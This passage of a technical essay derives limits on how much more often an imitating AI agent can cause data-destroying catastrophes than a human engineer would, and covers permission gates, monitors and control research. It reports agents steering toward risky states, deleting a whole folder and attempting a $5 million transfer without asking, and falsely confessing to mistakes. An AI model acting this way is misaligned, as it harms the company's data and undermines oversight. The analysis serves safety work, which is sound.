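We can get a limit for the whole run by tracking V divided by the product of all the g factors so far. The agent's choice multiplies V by g(h) on average. In a fair environment, the observation that follows may raise or lower V but leaves its average unchanged. The denominator is also multiplied by g(h), so the expected value of the quotient never rises. The quotient starts at p_D, so its expected value at the end of the run is at most p_D.

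At the end of the run, the quotient is zero if the data is safe and 1 divided by the product if the data is gone. Let G be the largest product of g over any run. Then the quotient is at least 1/G in every catastrophic run, so P_π(catastrophe)/G ≤ p_D, or

P_π(catastrophe) ≤ G p_D.

If no run contains more than K relevant decisions, at most K factors differ from 1 and G is at most e^(Kε). With 50 relevant decisions among 10,000 commands and ε = 0.1, the factor is e^5, or about 148, instead of e^1000. The per-action bound doesn't have to hold at the other 9,950 commands. If the bound is two-sided at the relevant decisions, K can also replace T in the two-sided formula, which lowers the factor to about 74 for a baseline of one in a billion.

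The largest product can still greatly overstate the risk. In the locked-database example, it is about e^24, from a run where the database happens to stay unlocked for all 10,000 steps. This is far less than the whole-run factor of e^500, but the exact ratio for the catastrophe was only 1.22.

### Why guarding the deletion is not enough

If a company applies the bound only to the command that destroys the data, the agent can still destroy the data far more often than the engineer would, because it can reach that decision more often. Suppose the engineer comes across a live database with no backup in one run in a million. It looks like a test copy, and she deletes it half the time, so she destroys the data in one run in two million. Now suppose the agent goes to that database in every run and then copies her exactly. It destroys the data in half its runs, a million times as often as she does,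 even though its probability of issuing the deletion command once there matches hers.

V is 5 × 10^-7 before the agent goes to the database and 0.5 once it is there. The choice to go there therefore has a g of a million, or 13.8 nats, while the choice to delete has a g of 1. So steering toward a situation where the engineer makes mistakes is a relevant decision.

The steering may also consist of many ordinary choices. Suppose the route to the database involves 20 choices, and the engineer makes each of them half the time. She takes the whole route in about one run in a million. A quantilizer that keeps the top half of her actions takes it in every run if those choices score slightly higher than the alternatives, even though each choice has a g of only 2.

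*DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for language model agents, separates immediately hazardous actions from actions that look harmless but contribute to a later hazard. It defines the first hazard step as the earliest step whose action would cause a concrete hazard if carried out. In this example, that step is the deletion. Stopping the agent there would save the data, but a limit on how much more often the agent deletes the data than the engineer does has to account for the 20 choices before the deletion.

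### A limit on the fatal act in every situation

The exponent disappears altogether under a stronger assumption, which has two parts:

- The catastrophe can happen only through a particular act, such as deleting a live customer volume, and the agent can perform that act at no more than K points in a run. These are the guarded points.
- At every guarded point, the engineer would perform the act with probability at most η, whatever has happened before. This includes situations that she would never get into herself.

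By the per-action bound, the agent performs the act at any one guarded point with probability at most e^ε η. Adding up over the K points gives

P_π(catastrophe) ≤ K e^ε η.

The agent can't raise this limit by steering, because the assumption covers every situation it could steer toward. The limit holds whatever the agent does at the other steps. With K = 50, ε = 0.1 and η = 10^-8, the limit is 5.5 × 10^-7, which is 10.5% above the engineer's own limit of Kη.

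The table compares the limits for a run of 10,000 commands at ε = 0.1. The middle column applies when the engineer reaches all 50 guarded points and takes the full risk η at each, and the last column applies when she seldom reaches them.

| What the company can show | Limit if p_D is 5 × 10^-7 | Limit if p_D is 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action bound at all 10,000 commands | vacuous | vacuous |
| No more than 50 relevant decisions | 7.4 × 10^-5 | 1.5 × 10^-7 |
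| Risk of at most η at 50 guarded points | 5.5 × 10^-7 | 5.5 × 10^-7 |

When p_D is 10^-9, the last row gives the higher of the two useful limits because Kη doesn't account for how rarely the engineer reaches a guarded point. If both sets of assumptions hold, the company can use the smaller limit.

The difference matters more in longer runs, where K usually grows with T. Suppose an agent that runs indefinitely makes one relevant decision a day. With a baseline of one in a billion, the limit e^(Kε) p_D becomes vacuous on day 208. With one guarded point a day, K e^ε η is only 4 × 10^-5 after ten years. A loose per-action bound also increases the risk much less with guarded points. Best-of-10 sampling multiplies the risk by at most 10 when applied at 50 guarded points, but could multiply it by 10^50 when applied at 50 relevant decisions.

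But the assumption about η is hard to meet. In the steering example, the engineer deletes the unprotected database half the time, so η is at least 0.5 and the limit excludes nothing. Engineers are careful partly by avoiding situations in which they would make mistakes, and the assumption doesn't account for this.

In *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), Christiano made the even stronger assumption that some policy never produces a catastrophic record of actions and observations, whatever the environment does. With that policy as the demonstrator, η is zero everywhere. A catastrophe here is an event that nobody is willing to let happen even once. During training, an oracle (for instance, a human analyst) can judge whether any imagined record is catastrophic. The agent can't consult the oracle while acting, and one catastrophic record in the real world counts as failure.

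In the proposed training, an adversary plays the part of the environment and tries to produce a catastrophic record. Whenever it succeeds, the record goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1. The agent returns to real work only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. Christiano thought this wouldn't be enough on its own, since a weak adversary can miss failures that the real environment produces.

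One commenter objected that if the oracle judges only by outcomes, no policy is safe in every environment, because in some environments the disks die whatever the agent does. The oracle has to judge the agent's decisions instead, or something has to limit the environment. Christiano's post already says that a record should count only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision. Similarly, under the definition of g, a disk that dies by itself raises V through an observation and adds nothing to the agent's factor.

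### Permission gates

A company can try to make K small by denying the agent's account permission to delete volumes, make payments or reach outside networks. It gives those permissions to a separate program, or gate, that the agent has to go through.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe such a gate. The language model can only propose actions from a finite list, in a fixed format. A checker that contains no language model allows or denies each proposal according to written rules and the current context, including who is asking. A trusted program then carries out the allowed actions. If the checker works correctly and there is no other route to the tools, nothing the model writes can cause a denied action to be carried out.

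Bhattarai and Vu were concerned with attackers who might hide instructions in a document the agent reads. They stress that the guarantee covers authorisation, not behaviour, because an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful message. A gate can therefore enforce K, but it does not supply values for η or ε at the points where it lets the agent through.

The company also has to count every step at which the agent could delete a live volume as a guarded point, not just the steps at which it asks to. If the permission stays open throughout a run, all 10,000 commands are guarded points, and at the same η the limit rises from 5.5 × 10^-7 to 1.1 × 10^-4. Allowing no more than 50 deletions doesn't help, because the first could be the catastrophic one. To get K = 50, the gate must open only 50 times and accept one command each time.

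A gate that blocks the deletion of any volume without a verified backup can also lower η. The agent can still steer toward the unprotected database, but neither the agent nor the engineer can delete it. As with any filter, the engineer has to work through the same gate.

The harder requirement is that the catastrophe can happen only through the guarded act. An agent that can't delete a volume may still be able to overwrite the files on it, destroy the encryption key, shorten how long the company keeps backups, or ask a colleague to delete it. Gates also can't prevent omissions, such as never testing the backup.

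Existing designs apply the idea with varying strictness. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs, blocking outside network access by default, and requiring a person's approval for payments, external emails, destructive operations and privilege changes. The security agent in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) can take only reversible measures by itself, such as isolating an email. Wiping data or destroying a credential requires a person. The agent must also supply a script that undoes each action it proposes.

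If a person stops 99 of every 100 fatal requests, approval lowers the limit for K = 50 from 5.5 × 10^-7 to 5.5 × 10^-9. But *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start to approve them by reflex. The design it describes denies some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and leaves only the rest to a person. This means fewer requests, but the rules then have to sort actions correctly by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do.

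*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) shows that a gate on irreversible actions can help even after an agent's reasoning has gone wrong. Agents falsely accused of making mistakes often undid correct work, and the gate reduced this over-correction by about 72%. However, more agents still confessed to mistakes they hadn't made with the gate than with an instruction to produce new evidence before undoing anything. A 72% cut is a factor of 3.6, or 1.3 nats, which is useful against a common failure but small compared with the factors that can build up over a long run.

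Two cases in *AgentAbstain* (2026) show why the company might not want to rely on the agent's own judgement at a guarded point. In one, Gemini 3 Flash received an instruction that began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting a whole folder. It deleted everything without asking, including the archive it had just made. In the other, a model attempted a $5 million transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held $4,825.33. A spending limit in a gate would have stopped the transfer whatever the balance.

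### Counting opportunities instead of turns

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, also count only the points at which a violation could occur, which they call safety-critical opportunities. Their result is a lower limit on failure. If an agent that has been safe so far always has at least a probability λ of violating a rule at the next opportunity, the probability of a violation within n opportunities is at least

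1 − (1 − λ)^n.

Shen and colleagues point out that n counts opportunities to cause a catastrophe, not conversation turns, so n is 1 for an agent that chats for a thousand turns and deletes one file.

Repeated opportunities don't always make a violation certain. If the risk is 1/2 at the first opportunity, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, the agent has a 29% chance of staying safe forever. Their theorem guarantees a violation in the long run only if the lower limits on the risk at each opportunity add up to infinity.

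They also tested how the length of a conversation affects a single opportunity. In a typical case, a user asks an agent to delete a file but to back it up first. After dozens of messages about unrelated subjects, the user asks the agent to resume the task. GPT-5.5 finished the task unsafely in 1.0% of runs when the user repeated the backup condition and in 12.4% when the user didn't. After a short conversation, the rate was 1.0% either way.

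The long conversation contained no further opportunity to delete anything, so a company can leave it out of K. But it made the unsafe deletion afterward about 12 times as likely, an increase of 2.5 nats, so the per-action bound also has to hold after long, distracting conversations.

Shen and colleagues' remedy stores each rule when the user states it, reminds the agent of the rule when the task resumes, and checks every proposed action before carrying it out. On a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the check alone reduced unsafe completions from 31.1% to 2.1%, the reminder alone reduced them to 4.3%, and the two together reduced them to 1.9%. With both, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs. By the 3/n rule, its true rate could still be about 0.6%, and possibly higher because the runs repeated the same 103 cases five times. The guarantee also depends on a language model recognising the rule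 and storing it correctly.

For an upper limit that grows linearly, there is Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. The method predicts how close a simulated car will come to other vehicles over the next n steps, and allows only manoeuvres that keep a safe distance. Let α be the chance that it misjudges the traffic conditions, and q the chance at each step that the car comes closer than the predicted minimum. The chance of coming too close is then at most α + nq over n steps. Over a longer run of T steps, it is at most

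⌈T/n⌉ (α + nq),

where ⌈T/n⌉ is the number of n-step blocks, rounded up. With n = 10, α = 10^-4 and q = 10^-5, the limit is 2% for 1,000 steps and 20% for 10,000.

Here q corresponds to η, because it must hold in every situation the car gets into. The limit also requires the filter to find an acceptable manoeuvre every time, which it may not. In simulated motorway merging with frequent changes in traffic, the method reduced collisions from 17.5% to 0.2%, while a fixed safety rule reduced them only to 6.7%. On three road layouts it hadn't trained on, collisions fell by 92% to 97%. These results support using the method to prevent common accidents, but they don't test the formula. Tomashevskiy leaves closer checks of the calibration to future work.

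### Estimating V, and missing a relevant decision

Nobody can calculate V for a real company's servers, because V depends on what the engineer would do after every possible history, including those she has never seen.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) estimate something similar for an agent that continues by itself. They ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. At each step they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had seen so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. They sorted the combinations into five risk levels, the highest being a violation, and counted how often the agent moved from one level to another. They used these counts to calculate the probability of a violation within the next few steps.

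In communication tasks, an agent that had reached even the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration, the chance was below 5% from every level. A monitor based on these estimates flagged 36 of 38 test runs that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged one step at a time flagged only 20 of the 38 and raised 13 false alarms. Much of the warning therefore came from the agent's earlier actions, as one would expect if steering matters.

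The figures need some caution because the labels and the monitor's inputs come from much the same rules, so the test measures how well the monitor predicts the labels, not real harm. The rules can't detect whether the agent removed the private data from an email, and they counted all 100 communication runs as violations. Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. This follows from their model, in which the chance of moving to a worse level never fades, but Shen and colleagues' example of a shrinking risk shows that the conclusion needn't hold for agents in general.

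The company can use the limit e^(Kε) p_D without knowing V, as long as it knows which decisions could change V. Counting an irrelevant decision as relevant makes K too large, so the limit is looser than necessary but still true. Missing a relevant decision can make the limit false.

Let m be the probability that the agent reaches a relevant decision that the company has missed. The proof still covers every run that contains no such decision. In the remaining runs, anything might happen, so the limit becomes

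P_π(catastrophe) ≤ e^(Kε) p_D + m.

If the agent reaches a missed decision in one run in 100,000, m alone is 10,000 times a baseline of one in a billion. The engineer's records put no limit on m, because m depends on where the agent goes rather than where she would go.

The limit rises much less if the per-action bound also holds at the missed decisions. Ten missed decisions at ε = 0.1 then multiply the limit by at most e, or about 2.7. So the company should enforce the bound at every command it can, even if it counts only some of them. For example, an agent that doesn't read a disk-health report may miss the only warning of a failing disk, even though reading the report appears to change nothing.

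### Harm that builds up in small steps

Counting relevant decisions helps little if nearly every decision is slightly relevant. In the backup example, each command that isn't a test multiplies V by 1.11, so all 200 commands are relevant and K equals T. The increases are tiny at first because V starts at about 7 in 10 billion, and it stays below 1% until the agent has issued 156 commands without a test. A monitor that looks for large jumps in V would therefore flag nothing for most of the run.

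The company can get a tighter bound by measuring how much each decision can affect the risk of catastrophe. At ε = 0.1, the per-action bound lets the agent move at most 9.5% of its probability from some commands to others. If the available commands differ in risk by no more than 1% of V, then g is at most 1.00095. Ten thousand such decisions could multiply the risk by at most about 13,500, instead of e^1000. That is still far too much for most purposes, so the differences in risk would have to be smaller.

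Current agents seem to handle this kind of risk poorly. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which automatically generates test scenarios for agents, found some of its highest failure rates in long-horizon instability (71.5%) and objective drift (67.7%). It concludes that permissions and sandboxes can partly limit clear boundary violations, but that problems like these depend more on whether the agent keeps to its task over many turns.

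In Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment*, a situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so developers can collect new data and retrain a system before its mistakes add up to serious damage. He defines the value of an output as the expected utility if the AI produces that output now and is aligned from then on. This is defined like Q, but with utility in place of the probability of catastrophe and an aligned system in place of the engineer. The total loss compared with an aligned system is the sum of the losses from each output, because each loss is measured from the value after the previous output.

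Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss over T outputs to the order of ρk√T or less, where ρ is the most a single output can cost and k is the number of outputs before retraining can take effect. If ρ is $1 and k is 100, this allows an average loss of about $1 per output over 10,000 outputs and 10 cents per output over a million, ignoring constants. The average shrinks because the system keeps learning from its mistakes. But if one command can destroy data worth $10 million, the bound allows a loss of $100 billion over 10,000 outputs, so it gives no protection.

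The proof requires a convex loss function. Neural networks don't have one, and Christiano argues only informally that they would do about as well. He also warns that low stakes don't make a situation safe. A world with many safeguards could still deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understood well enough to correct.

### When the engineer would fail too

A limit on how far the agent can exceed p_D is useless when p_D is close to 1. Suppose ransomware is in the company's servers and could destroy the data at any moment, and the engineer doesn't know how to stop it. An exact copy of her would lose the data too. Almost every decision is relevant, because every command that fails to stop the ransomware gives it more time. The agent can help only by doing something she probably wouldn't do.

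*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that can occasionally let an advisor choose an action, and proves a limit on how much the agent loses in environments with traps it can't recover from. Her earlier post, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017), covers advisors who can't prevent a catastrophe themselves. The environment has safe states, dangerous states and corrupt states, where the catastrophe has happened. In safe states, the advisor must never take an action that loses value in the long run. In dangerous states, a catastrophe may occur at a rate of up to about δ per step, even with the advisor in charge.

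If the best policy needs τ steps on average to reach safety, its risk is about δτ. This has the same form as Kη, with δ as the risk at each point and τ as the number of points.

In Kosoy's example, reaching safety requires a secret code of n binary digits, and the catastrophe has a probability on the order of n^-5 at each step. The advisor tries digits at random but recognises the complete code. For n = 30, finding the code this way takes about a billion steps, so at a risk of 4 × 10^-8 per step, the catastrophe almost certainly happens first. Anyone who knew the code would need only 30 steps and would face a total risk of about one in a million.

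Kosoy's agent starts with a fixed list of possible environments and uses the advisor's reactions to work out which one it is in. As the code's length in digits, n, grows, the agent's risk of catastrophe shrinks at least as fast as n^(-1/4), while the advisor's approaches 1. The agent can therefore succeed where the advisor would almost certainly fail. No bound of the form e^(Kε) p_D could establish this. The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes, though. Ignoring constants, it allows a risk of 43% at n = 30 and reaches 1% only at n = 100 million.
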